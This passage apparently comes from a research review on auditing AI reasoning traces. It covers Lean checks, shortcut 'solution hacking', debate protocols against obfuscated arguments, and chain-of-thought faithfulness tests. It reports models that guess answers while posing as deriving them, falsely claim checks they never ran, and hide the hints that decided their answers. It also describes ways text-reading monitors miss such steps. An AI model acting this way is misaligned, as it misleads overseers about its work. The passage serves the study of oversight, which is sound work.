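*HERMES* (2025) adds a check on the translation. After a step compiles in Lean, a model translates it back into ordinary language, and a language model judges whether the two versions are equivalent. The system tries to prove the step only if they are. If they differ, it can retry the translation, up to a limit that the user sets. Bastounis and colleagues consider this kind of back-translation inadequate for whole papers. It is more practical for a single step, where there is much less to compare, but the combined check is still only as reliable as the language model's judgement of equivalence, even though Lean checks the proof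 exactly.

Asking a model to write all the Lean code has worked badly, at least with a small training budget. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model wrote its reasoning in ordinary language and then a complete Lean proof. It earned the reward for a verified proof on 13.77% of problems in one set of logic puzzles and 4.35% in another. The few proofs that compiled typically consisted of a single automatic command that bore little resemblance to the written reasoning. Even a perfect success rate with such proofs would not have helped much, because a single command that solves the whole puzzle does not check the individual steps.

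### Traces in a restricted syntax

Developers can train a model to write its trace in a form that programs can read, which avoids the need to translate free text. *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited* (2025) uses a syntax resembling the programming language Python. Each step has a name from a short list for the task, along with its inputs and outputs. The steps don't have to run as code, so they can include judgements such as whether a medical note mentions hypertension.

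People then write rules that every trace for the task should satisfy, and a program checks each trace against them. In the stroke-risk example, the rules could require one step for each of the eight scoring criteria and the patient's age as the input to both age criteria. They would catch both the skipped age criterion and the comparison of 75 with the patient's weight. But they would pass a step that took the right note as its input and misread it.

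The same work tests an automatic audit that learns the usual patterns of steps from a collection of traces and flags unusual traces. Nobody has to write rules for each task, and the flagged traces tend to contain more errors. However, an unusual trace can be correct, and a mistake the model makes consistently will look normal.

Both kinds of audit require a task with a recognisable routine, such as calculating a clinical score. Proving a new theorem usually doesn't follow one. For proofs, the modular critic described earlier is a compromise between free text and formal code.

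### Trusting Lean

Most people who accept a Lean-checked theorem won't have checked anything themselves. Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral mathematician, argues in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that trusting Lean is "basically an appeal to authority". He believes Lean-verified claims, but he holds that he doesn't know OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. In this he follows Descartes, who would accept only what he could not doubt.

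Friedman argues that mathematicians test a claim by trying to refute it, and that the attempt improves their intuition. Someone who tries to picture a straight line crossing a circle at three points, for example, soon sees why no line can. He also describes proof as a kind of dialogue in which a prover has to answer a sceptic's objections. He accepts that Lean mechanises the sceptic's part, but considers its certificate a poor substitute for a person who has raised the objections and understood the answers.

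He is right that most users rely on other people. They trust the kernel's developers, whoever compiled the code and whoever compared the statements, and even Buzzard needed a borrowed machine for the 13-million-line Fermat proof. But mathematicians already accept many published theorems without reading the proofs, trusting the author and one or two referees. Lean's verdict is easier to test than theirs. A doubter can rerun the proof, use a kernel written by someone else, and concentrate on the statement and its definitions without reading every line of the argument.

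Recent AI systems also let mathematicians formally verify their own papers, according to Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026), which gives instructions for anyone with a subscription to a leading model. Anthropic expects formal proofs to accompany papers routinely, because human referees may not otherwise keep up with AI-generated work, but it doesn't think formal proofs should replace a readable account. Supporters of formalization disagree about how fast to proceed. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) favour a large, coordinated effort but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

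None of this fully answers Friedman's point about understanding, and Fermat's Last Theorem shows why that point matters. In 1993 a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap in Andrew Wiles's first proof, and Wiles needed a year to repair it. If a sufficiently capable model were asked to formalize that manuscript today, it might close the gap by itself, and readers of the correct Lean file might never learn that the written proof was flawed.

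## Steps whose correctness is hard to test

A proof assistant can check a claim only after someone has stated it precisely, and many steps in a reasoning trace don't make a precise claim. Others do, but an auditor has little to check the claim against. The table lists five kinds of step that are hard to mark as simply correct or incorrect.

| Kind of step | Example | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| True but unjustified claim | "The angles at B and D are equal", with no reason given | Auditors differ on how much a reader may fill in |
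| Choice of strategy | "Let's try induction" | A plan is not true or false |
| Step that the model later withdraws | "The sequence is arithmetic… wait, the third term is 8, not 7" | The claim is wrong, but the answer doesn't rest on it |
| Judgement in law or medicine | "The ban was proportionate" | Informed people weigh the same facts differently |
| Decisive step replaced by a guess | "The first few terms suggest this formula" | Every line may be accurate without ruling out other answers |

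Critics often accept claims that are true but unjustified, as they did in the tests on university proofs. A benchmark can set a standard for how much justification a step needs, but most reasoning traces come with no such standard.

An auditor can often ignore a choice of strategy and check only the steps that follow from it, but not if the choice itself can mislead. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, consider an AI agent doing social science research. The agent could calculate statistics for hundreds of subgroups and then analyse only the most surprising one. If it tested 200 subgroups with no real effect, about ten would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance. An auditor who sees only the chosen result may find no wrong step.

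### Right answers from shortcuts

Science benchmarks usually mark only the final answer, so a model can earn full credit for a good guess. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) use the term "solution hacking" for cases where a model gets the right answer but, at an essential step, replaces the reasoning that the problem was meant to test with a search, a guess or a recalled result. The same technique can be legitimate elsewhere, such as trying out possible roots of an equation when trial is an accepted method for that problem and the model covers every possibility.

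One problem asked for a formula for a sequence that is defined in terms of itself. The model listed the terms 1, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9, noted that the tenth term is 16, and guessed that the nth term is n times the golden ratio (about 1.618), rounded down. Those terms fit the guess, but they also fit any other multiplier from 1.6 to just under 1.667. A multiplier of 1.65, for example, first gives a different result at the eighth term, which is 13 instead of 12. Every line about the listed terms can therefore be true while the solution proves nothing about the rest. Checking more terms would narrow the range, but a proof has to start from the rule that defines the sequence.

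A chemistry problem asked for a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. The model recalled thallium sulfate and confirmed that it fits, but didn't calculate the percentages for thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%). Ren and colleagues contrast this with a solution to a similar problem. That solution also tested candidates, but it first derived an equation that the metal had to satisfy, then used it to rule out the alternatives.

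Some solutions that Ren and colleagues count as shortcuts do prove their answers. Their main example asks for six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and multiplied nearby primes until the product matched. A whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so the match proves the answer, although Ren and colleagues object that it confirms only that the candidate fits. Someone who needs the six primes can rely on them, even if an examiner might reasonably refuse credit for the method. The rates below combine such solutions with guesses that prove nothing.

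A model can also report a check that it never carried out. In one solution, the model claimed to have checked exhaustively that 987,643 was prime, but the number equals 23² × 1,867. Real trial division would have found a factor at the ninth prime, 23. The human expert did the arithmetic and found that the claim was false, but the model auditing the solution accepted it. This step is hard to test only for an auditor who reads without calculating, since a short program would reject it.

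### How often experts and models found shortcuts

Ren and colleagues had experts with doctorates label 300 solutions by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The problems came from olympiads and from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. One expert judged each solution, following written guidelines, and later reviewed their own labels. The experts found shortcuts in 103 of the 293 solutions that the published counts cover (35.2%).

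The researchers deliberately included many solutions that an automatic audit had flagged, so that result does not estimate how common shortcuts are. After correcting for this, they estimate rates of about 37% in mathematics, 22% in physics and 38% in chemistry for the same three models. The chemistry estimate is odd because it is higher than the 33.0% that experts found in the sample, where flagged solutions were overrepresented. Applying the audit's published error rates for each subject gives about 33%, 21% and 33%.

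The three models then judged the solutions as a panel. No model judged its own work, so each solution had two judges, and the panel flagged it only if both agreed. The table treats the experts' labels as correct. The acceptance rates and the column for flagging nothing were calculated from the published figures.

| Subject | Shortcuts found by experts (%) | Panel agreed with expert (%) | Flagging nothing would agree (%) | Shortcuts caught by panel (%) | Clean solutions accepted by panel (%) |
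|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 45.9 | 79.6 | 54.1 | 76 | 83 |
| Physics | 26.5 | 81.6 | 73.5 | 58 | 90 |
| Chemistry | 33.0 | 64.9 | 67.0 | 44 | 75 |
| All | 35.2 | 75.4 | 64.8 | 61 | 83 |

In chemistry, the panel agreed with experts slightly less often than a rule that never flags anything would. Ren and colleagues attribute many of the misses in chemistry and physics to work that the judges did not do themselves, such as calculating the metal content of rival compounds. Only one expert labeled each solution, so the study can't show how often two experts would agree, and the experts marked some cases as borderline.

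On a larger set of 3,528 solutions by eleven models, the panel flagged 28.3% of solutions to competition problems and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 2.2% on a separate set of easy problems. These figures include solutions with wrong answers. Among solutions whose answers were marked correct, the flagged share ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, the weakest model tested. For GPT-5.5 it was 21.0%.

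The rates for the better models on hard problems could be too high or too low, although Ren and colleagues call all these rates lower bounds. They reason that the panel missed a larger share of the shortcuts than the share of clean solutions it wrongly flagged. But clean solutions are usually more numerous, so wrongly flagged solutions can outnumber missed shortcuts. At the overall error rates in the table, the panel would overstate any true rate below about 30%. Wrong flags must be much rarer on easy problems, where the panel flagged almost nothing.

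A critic that looks for wrong steps was a poor way to find shortcuts. In a test on 226 solutions with correct answers, it flagged 85% of the shortcut solutions, but it also flagged 53% of the honest ones for small slips, so a flag was weak evidence that the model had taken a shortcut. The paper argues instead that shortcuts evade such critics because each step may be sound, but this critic passed only 15% of the shortcut solutions.

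Asking the models for a proper derivation and allowing them to give up removed many of the doubtful solutions. Under the strictest instructions, the flagged share fell from 22.3% to 6.9%, and the models declined to answer 22.5% of the problems. Overall accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, but the share of answers that were both correct and free of flagged shortcuts fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. The same kind of panel judged the results, so some of the improvement could come from better-disguised shortcuts.

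### Steps that a model withdraws

Long traces often include ideas that the model tries and drops. For example, a model might write, "Suppose the sequence is arithmetic. Then the third term would be 7, but it is 8." This contains no mistake, because it only works out what an assumption implies. If the model instead asserts that the sequence is arithmetic and takes it back ten lines later, the trace does contain a mistake, but the answer may be unaffected. A single label of "correct" or "wrong" can't record both whether the trace contains a mistake and whether the mistake affected the answer.

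He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, use several labels instead. Their benchmark, DeltaBench, has 1,236 traces in mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. They split each trace at blank lines and had GPT-4 group the pieces into sections, each covering one subtask. The average trace has 16 sections. Annotators with master's degrees or doctorates then recorded whether each section

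- starts a new strategy,
- helps to reach the right answer,
- contains an error and, if so, where the first one is,
- reconsiders earlier work and, if so, whether it does so correctly.

For the arithmetic sequence, the section with the false claim would count as wrong, and the later section that withdraws it would count as a correct reflection. These labels are more informative than one verdict on the whole trace. But they don't connect the two sections, so someone using them still has to work out whether the answer depends on the error.

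The annotators judged 27% of sections redundant and about 68% of reflections useless. But He and colleagues count a reflection as effective only if it leads to the right answer, so one that fixes a mistake could count as useless if another mistake makes the answer wrong. They also chose traces that automatic checks had flagged as likely to contain errors, which probably raises the share of reflections judged useless.

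The best critic tested, GPT-4 Turbo, scored only 40.8 on an ordinary F1 for finding the wrong sections. All the critics tested are now old, but a more lasting difficulty is that a critic that reads a trace in order judges each claim before reaching any later step where the model withdraws it. Scorers such as GPRM avoid this by reading the whole trace before they judge.

### Judgement, rubrics and citations

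Medical reasoning often mixes rules with judgement. In the stroke-risk example, an auditor can check each of the eight rules against the patient's notes. Suppose the patient also falls often, which makes bleeding more dangerous. Two competent doctors might then agree on the score but disagree about whether he should still take a blood-thinning drug, because that decision requires judgement.

A rubric can miss part of such a judgement, as a study of human-rights cases by Raina and colleagues shows. One case concerned restrictions on printouts and photocopies sent to prisoners in Türkiye. The European Court of Human Rights found the restriction proportionate, partly because staff could not reasonably search large numbers of loose pages for hidden messages. GPT-5.4 went through the proportionality step but missed this practical point. Its answer would have passed a rubric that required only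 that the step be present. The students grading the answer could give it a low mark for quality because they had the Court's reasoning to compare it with, which graders would not have for a new case.

Their comparison could also be unfair to the model. GPT-5.4 leaned towards "no" on whether the restriction was lawful, while the Court said "yes". But the Court knew from the parties' submissions, which the model had not seen, that neither side disputed the point. A reference answer is a reliable standard only if its author and the model worked from the same information.

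A detailed description of the Court's test improved the model's writing but not its predictions of the Court's decisions. The students rated its coverage of the steps at 4.45 out of 5 with the description and 3.95 without it. The predictions were right 77% of the time with the description and 82% without it, a difference of one case. Always predicting a violation would also have been right 77% of the time.

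A program can confirm that a cited paragraph exists, but someone still has to read it to decide whether it supports the claim. GPT-5.4 cited numbered paragraphs from the facts of each case, and every paragraph it cited existed. It found 81–86% of the available paragraphs that the Court had relied on, but it cited about 21 paragraphs per case, compared with the Court's 13, which leaves more for someone to read.

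More specific rubrics seem to help. Raina and colleagues describe a benchmark based on Greek bar exams, in which model judges matched experts only when they had rubrics tied to particular passages in expert-marked answers. They also cite a study in which dividing legal answers into single points brought a model judge closer to experts without any reference answer. Ren and colleagues' evidence from science is more mixed. They used the experts' labels to refine their instructions, which helped most in mathematics. But GPT-5.2 flagged 73% of solutions under the strictest version, so they gave that model an earlier version. Even when a rubric includes comparing rival compounds, the judge still has to get the chemistry right.

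### Auditing without an answer key

An auditor who doesn't know the right answer can still check whether the steps support the answer given. *RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026) tests this with a model auditor, usually GPT-4o, that sees a reasoning trace but not the correct answer. The auditor checks whether the conclusion follows, whether evidence supports the claims and whether the trace considers alternatives. For questions about cause and effect, it also checks whether the evidence is of a kind that could establish a cause. The model that wrote the trace then gets the objections and revises its answer.

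In one experiment, researchers added a confident but wrong hint to grade-school math problems. In one trace, the model calculated 20 + 25 = 45 but answered 50 to match the hint. When the auditor pointed out the contradiction, the model went back to 45. Llama 3.3 70B solved 96.2% of the problems without hints, 90.2% with them, and 96.6% after a firmly worded audit. The study compares audited answers with a single unaudited attempt, so part of the recovery could come from the second try.

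A politely worded audit helped less than a firm one and sometimes lowered accuracy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy with hints was 95.4%. It fell to 94.4% after the polite audit and rose to 98.0% after the firm one. Chang and Geng attribute this to tone, but the two audits in their example also differ in content, since the polite auditor repeats the wrong hint and suggests that the model has overlooked a fee.

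The method worked much less well on 1,000 questions about cause and effect. The auditor detected between 77% and 91% of the errors, depending on the model, but about half of the detected errors remained after revision. The models also abandoned 21–32% of their correct answers. The net effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 2.2 percentage points to a gain of 9.7.

In 51 cases, no version of the audit led any model to the right answer. The traces were well organised and consistent, but their conclusions were wrong. Suppose a model's reasoning relies on the assumption that people who choose to take a vitamin are otherwise just like people who don't, and it concludes that the vitamin works because the people who take it are healthier. The conclusion follows from the assumption, so an auditor can't find the error by comparing the steps with the answer, and needs to know something about people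 who take vitamins.

*A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (Shukla, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score that uses more than one trace. It combines the validity of the steps, the support they give the answer, agreement among repeated answers and similarity among the traces that lead to the most common answer. The score is a weighted geometric mean, so one very weak component reduces it sharply. With equal weights, three components at 0.9 and one at 0.1 give a score of 52 out of 100, whereas an ordinary average would give 70. The paper includes a plan for testing the score but reports no results. It also warns that repeated traces can agree because they share a misconception, the same weakness found in the 51 cases.

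### Flaws that nobody can locate

Sometimes an auditor has good reason to believe that an argument is wrong but can't find the wrong step. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020). They were testing debate as a way to supervise AI systems, with people playing the AI's part. Two debaters defended different answers to a physics question and broke their arguments into smaller claims until they reached one that a less expert judge could assess. The dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate.

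Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has publicly factored. A standard test quickly shows that it is not prime, without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without learning something about where the factors are. The dishonest debater can then split each range again and again, and almost every small range the judge looks at will contain no factor.

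Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool anyone for long, because a judge could learn that factoring is hard and discount the argument. They worry more about ordinary arguments built by a similar method. The debater repeatedly chooses a plausible subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. After enough repetitions, an argument for a wrong answer probably depends on false claims, but even the debater doesn't know which claims are false.

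Checking steps at random will probably miss the flaws if they are rare. If one step of a 1,000-step argument is wrong, an auditor who checks 50 steps has a 5% chance of finding it. If 100 steps are wrong, an auditor who checks only 30 will find at least one about 96% of the time. Sampling is therefore nearly useless for arguments that one wrong step can invalidate, though it is useful for those that would fail only if many steps were wrong.

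The honest arguments in these debates were also long, and many of their steps mattered. Some had around 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater. If 30 independent claims each have a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only 74%. Writing out the whole argument for a full check may also be impossible because, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, the version that people can judge may be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own version is short.

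### Betting on where the flaw is

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) offer a reply that doesn't require anyone to find the flaw. One model, the prover, divides a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that they are true, separately and together. The prover then picks a subclaim and bets that the estimate for it is too high or too low. The debate moves to that subclaim and continues in the same way until it reaches a claim that a person can judge directly.

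Suppose an argument depends on ten subclaims, exactly one is false, and neither model can identify it. The estimator can assign a 90% chance to each subclaim being true and a 0% chance to all ten being true. The prover picks one subclaim and bets that 90% is too low. If a person then judged that subclaim, the prover would gain 0.1 if it were true and lose 0.9 if it were false. Because the prover can't locate the false subclaim, its expected gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9, or zero. The estimator has also rejected the argument without locating it.

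A dishonest estimator can use the same tactic against a sound argument. If all ten subclaims are true, it can give each a 90% chance of being true and claim that one is false. The prover gains 0.1 whichever subclaim it picks, but that is a small penalty for an estimator that was completely wrong about the main claim. The estimator can shrink the penalty further by repeating the tactic at the next level.

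The protocol therefore needs an assumption called stability. This means that if each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the main conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number that should be small. For a claim that two thirds of studies support a drug, ρ is 4, because reversing the majority means overturning a quarter of the favourable studies. For an argument that needs all ten of its subclaims, ρ is 10, and for one that needs all 1,000, it is 1,000. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of levels. With five levels, that is about 1,000 debates when ρ is 4 and 100,000 when it is 10.

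Besides stability, the theorem requires that an honest prover know the right answer to every subclaim that could come up, and that the person at the end judge correctly. Correct human judgment is a strong assumption, given how often qualified reviewers disagree. The estimator may also need more computation than the prover by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per level, so that number has to stay small. The guarantee holds only on average over many questions, and only if training brings both models to the strategies in the theorem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have not yet tested this by training models. Their first version of the theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of them later found and corrected the error.

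If an argument is unstable, the estimator can win, so the protocol still protects against a false conclusion. But the estimator can also win against a true conclusion whose only available proof is unstable. The protocol's protection against obfuscated arguments therefore comes partly from rejecting sound arguments that look the same, which leaves much of the original problem unsolved. This is a serious limit for mathematics, where one wrong step can invalidate a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean and reserve debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

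Li, Xun and colleagues improve the guarantee but still require stability. In their version, the second debater either picks a subclaim to examine or wins the debate by showing that the argument is too sensitive to small errors. Suppose the first debater claims that two thirds of papers support a conclusion, when most do not. At least a quarter of the supposedly supportive papers must then be misdescribed, so eleven random picks would include one about 96% of the time. If the claim is that 50 out of 99 papers support the conclusion, a single misdescribed paper could reverse the majority, and the second debater might have to check all 50 to find it. The new rules let the second debater reject that argument as too sensitive.

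This protocol works for each individual question, not just on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. But Li, Xun and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses only people's verdicts and makes no assumption about how those verdicts relate to one another. Better debate rules alone will therefore not solve the problem of long arguments in which every step matters.

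## Whether the written steps produced the answer

When asked how it added 36 and 59, the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku describes the school method of adding the units, carrying the one and adding the tens. Each step is correct, but researchers who traced the model's computation found that it had also used stored patterns that its description leaves out, such as one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one of several cases in which a sound explanation misdescribes how a model reached its answer.

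An auditor should accept the description as arithmetic, but not as an account of how the model got 95. Such an account has to be faithful. Barez and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it identifies every causally important factor and correctly describes how those factors led to the answer. It need not list every internal operation. A faithful explanation can include a false step if the model relied on that mistake.

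Some researchers also use the word for logical consistency. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a collection of expert-labelled traces, counts gaps and contradictions as unfaithful.

### Changing a step and watching the answer

If an answer depends on a step, introducing an error into that step should usually make the answer wrong. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) start with a problem that a model has solved correctly. They change one step, for example by turning a 2 into a 7, delete everything after it, and have the model continue. The model may ignore the change, notice and correct it, or carry it through to a wrong answer.

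With Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, the planted error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on grade-school mathematics, 22.3% on multiple-choice knowledge questions and 40.9% on harder reasoning tasks. The model's normal accuracy falls in the same order, from 86.5% to 57.9%. Jia and Mu conclude that written steps constrain the answer more when the task is harder for the model, and that the kind of change hardly matters. The second claim seems too strong, because on multistep arithmetic a changed number led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time, while misleading sentences did so at most about 24% of the time.

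If the answer stays the same after a step is changed, that doesn't prove the model ignored the original step. As in Levy and colleagues' deletion experiment, the model may get the information it needs from the problem statement. Barez and colleagues also point to evidence that models often have several internal routes to the same result, and can use another when one is blocked.

Deleting a step has similar problems. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) remove one sentence at a time from a finished trace and check whether the answer changes. In their opening example, an 11-step trace diagnoses a man with kidney injury after a heart procedure. Step 3 mentions a raised count of one type of white blood cell, and step 11 gives the diagnosis. Across 486 medical questions, deleting any one step changed Claude Opus 4.6's answer less than 2% of the time. They call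 such reasoning decorative, but when step 3 is deleted, the model can still read the diagnosis in step 11, so its answer could stay the same even if step 3 had helped produce it.

Their results for Kimi-K2.5, an open Chinese model, show that deleting one sentence can reveal little about whether a model needed its written steps. Kimi solved 2% of grade-school mathematics problems when told to answer directly and 96% when it wrote out its steps, so it clearly needed to write something. Yet deleting one sentence changed its answer only 1.4% of the time, probably because the remaining sentences contained enough information to reach the same answer. The same test changed the answer of OpenAI's o4-mini 87.5% of the time.

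In *Auditing Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness for Trustworthy AI*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Saffarini plants an error in a model's own trace, then asks the model for both the answer that the altered reasoning leads to and an answer worked out from scratch. This helps to distinguish a model that can't follow the altered trace from one that follows it but doesn't use it. Saffarini tested eleven models from Anthropic and OpenAI, using 30 problems and four kinds of error: a wrong calculation, a reversed inference, a swapped fact and a deleted step.

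Saffarini scored 56.1% of the 1,320 trials as faithful. The newest large models scored 67–69% and the smallest 35–42%. A companion paper, *Decorative Chain-of-Thought*, reports that in about a fifth of trials the model could repeat the altered reasoning when asked but kept its original answer. Ignoring a planted error helps a model get the right answer, but it makes the trace less reliable as an explanation of that answer.

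Saffarini also asked the models whether an altered trace contained an error. They said yes in 4.1% of trials with a hint and 1.5% without one. When the traces had a "Step 1, Step 2" layout, apparent detection rose above 95%, which Saffarini attributes to simple text matching. A result that depends this much on layout is a poor measure of how well models find errors. GPT-5, one of the eleven models, did far better on Hard2Verify, where it had to judge every step.

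### Adding a hint

Experimenters can also add an influence to the prompt and check whether it appears in the trace. For example, they ask a question, then ask it again with a hint such as "the answer is C". If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch. In tests that Barez and colleagues cite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

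These rates vary widely. Barez and colleagues cite another study in which DeepSeek-R1's rate was 59%. Basu and Chakraborty report that *Lie to Me* (2026) tested twelve open models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a trace that doesn't mention a hint may only be incomplete, since any written account has to leave out most of what happens inside a model. With a larger computing budget, mentions of the hint rose to as much as 90% in some settings. They also found that an unmentioned hint can change the answer through the written steps, for instance by leading the model to write a different premise, in which case the steps still helped produce the answer.

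That is a good reason not to call the whole trace fake, but if the hint decided the answer, the trace still omits the main reason the model chose C. A trace that does mention the hint may still be unfaithful elsewhere. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that these tests plant one known cue and measure one predefined behaviour.

### Ordinary questions

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful traces without planting anything in the prompts. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, lies south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered no, on the grounds that India is in the northern hemisphere. When they asked whether Salar de Arizaro lies south of the Ajay River, it usually answered no again, this time on the grounds that "south of" means little for places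 on different continents. Each trace looks reasonable on its own, but the model can't have applied the same standard to both questions.

They tested 15 models on 4,834 such pairs, with ten responses to each question. A pair counted as unfaithful only if

- accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points,
- the model leaned towards "yes" or "no" across similar questions, and
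- the version it did worse on was one where that lean gave the wrong answer.

The rates ranged from 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 0.37%. These models are now old, and the strict criteria would exclude milder cases.

The reversed wording may also lead a model to recall different facts. If so, inconsistent release dates for the same film could accurately reflect the model's unreliable recall. In the typical model, about half of the unfaithful pairs involved only inconsistent facts. Arcuschin and colleagues think the selective pattern of these errors suggests rationalisation, but faulty recall remains possible. The roughly 18% of pairs in which the model kept the same facts but changed its argument are stronger evidence of rationalisation. In a separate test on university competition problems, the researchers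 found unacknowledged leaps of logic much like the shortcut solutions in the previous section.

### Reading the model's internal activity

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a model's internal state, rather than its answers, to try to measure when it settles on an answer. Their method, the logit lens, converts the internal state at a given layer into probabilities for the next word. They count the model as committed to the correct answer if that answer has a probability above 0.3 after a step, then check whether the trace has stated it yet.

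The internal signal and the text agreed at 61.9% of steps across nine open models and seven sets of problems. Li and colleagues sorted the disagreements into five overlapping types. The most common, at 58%, was the "confabulated step", which they interpret as text written after the model's answer was determined.

The definition of a confabulated step doesn't guarantee that interpretation. It requires only that the signal and the text disagree and that the probability barely moves, which can also happen if the trace has mentioned the answer while the probability stays low. About 85% of confabulated steps came from traces in which the signal did not run two or more steps ahead of the text, so many may be of this kind. An experiment gives better evidence that confabulated steps contribute little to the answer. Replacing their text left accuracy almost unchanged, while replacing neighbouring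 or random steps reduced it more.

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) also finds that a model's answer often becomes fixed in a single step, well before the reasoning trace ends. Stopping at that step shortened traces by up to 55% with little loss of performance.

### Can a judge see this in the text?

Li and colleagues also had three language models assign one of the five labels to each of 300 traces. The models agreed well with one another (agreement coefficient 0.78), but their majority verdict matched the label based on internal activity in only 24% of cases. Li and colleagues conclude that confabulated steps look like real deliberation to anyone who reads only the text.

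They caution that the judges labelled whole traces, while the internal measure labelled individual steps. A judge may correctly label a trace "premature convergence", meaning that the model settled on the answer at least two steps before stating it, even if the trace also contains dozens of confabulated steps. This could explain why the judges chose premature convergence 82% of the time although confabulated steps were the most common type in the step-level count. It explains less of the 24% figure, for which the judges and the internal measure apparently each gave every trace a single label.

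Other details also make the 24% figure weak evidence that text hides what internal measurements reveal. The judges saw summary signals from the measurement process as well as the text. Their agreement looks less impressive by kappa, at 0.36, because they chose one label, premature convergence, so often. If the 300 traces were spread evenly over the five labels, a judge that always chose it would match 20% of them. That label means that the model settled early, so the judges had hardly mistaken the traces for ordinary deliberation.

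Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, provide a better test because they both judge and measure individual steps. Like Math-Shepherd, they have the model continue its reasoning repeatedly from a given point. They run 50 continuations from just before a step and 50 from just after it, then compare how often the model reaches its original answer. They count a step as consequential if it changes that share by more than 10 percentage points. In one trace, a sentence about a possible error in the problem setup did not change the share. A very similar sentence about the coordinates of point A raised it from about 52% to 94%, because it led the model to a sign error.

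On traces from Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, fewer than one step in forty was consequential. The best untrained judge achieved about one-ninth of the highest score that measurement noise allowed. Critics trained for the task did better, but mainly on traces that ended in a wrong answer. Among the 0.5% of steps they rated most influential, 55–60% were consequential in those traces, compared with 8–16% in traces that ended correctly. Because of the noise, even a perfect judge would have reached only about 61% on traces with wrong answers and 72% on traces with correct ones.

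Models have trouble seeing which steps influenced the outcome, like the people in Levy and colleagues' experiment, who did little better than guess. This doesn't quite test faithfulness, because if a model would reliably carry out a calculation anyway, writing it down doesn't change the chance of reaching the answer, even though the answer depends on the calculation.

### Finding wrong steps from the computation

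A model's internal activity may also help show whether a step is correct. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* tests a method for this on Llama 3.1 8B. The method first replaces some of the model's components with trained substitutes called transcoders, which do roughly the same calculation but with only a few features active at a time. Some of these features have a recognisable role, such as multiplication.

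For each written step, the researchers trace the computation back from the model's output and build a graph that links the input words, the active features and the possible next words. Each link has a weight that shows how much one contributes to another. They reduce the graph to numbers, such as how many features are active, how strongly they affect the output and how densely they are connected. A classifier trained on labelled steps then uses these numbers to predict whether a step is wrong.

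The table gives the chance that the classifier rates a random wrong step as more suspicious than a random correct one. Guessing would score 50.

| Steps tested | Trained on the same task | Best result when trained on another task | Best rival method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic expressions | 92.5 | 69.6 | 76.5 |
| Logical expressions | 75.9 | 61.6 | 58.8 |
| Grade-school word problems | 70.2 | 57.0 | 62.6 |

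The classifier beats every competing method on the task it was trained for but transfers poorly to other tasks. When trained on logic and tested on word problems, it scored 44.4, worse than guessing. Wrong steps apparently produce different patterns in different kinds of task.

The rival methods all use the model's output probabilities or internal states, not the text of the steps, so the comparison doesn't show that the graph reveals more than a critic could find by reading. For arithmetic and logic, the graph couldn't reveal more, because a simple program produced the correct labels by reading the steps. For word problems, a larger language model labeled the steps, with some human review. The classifier would also be impractical for word problems, since catching 95% of wrong steps would mean flagging about 80% of correct ones.

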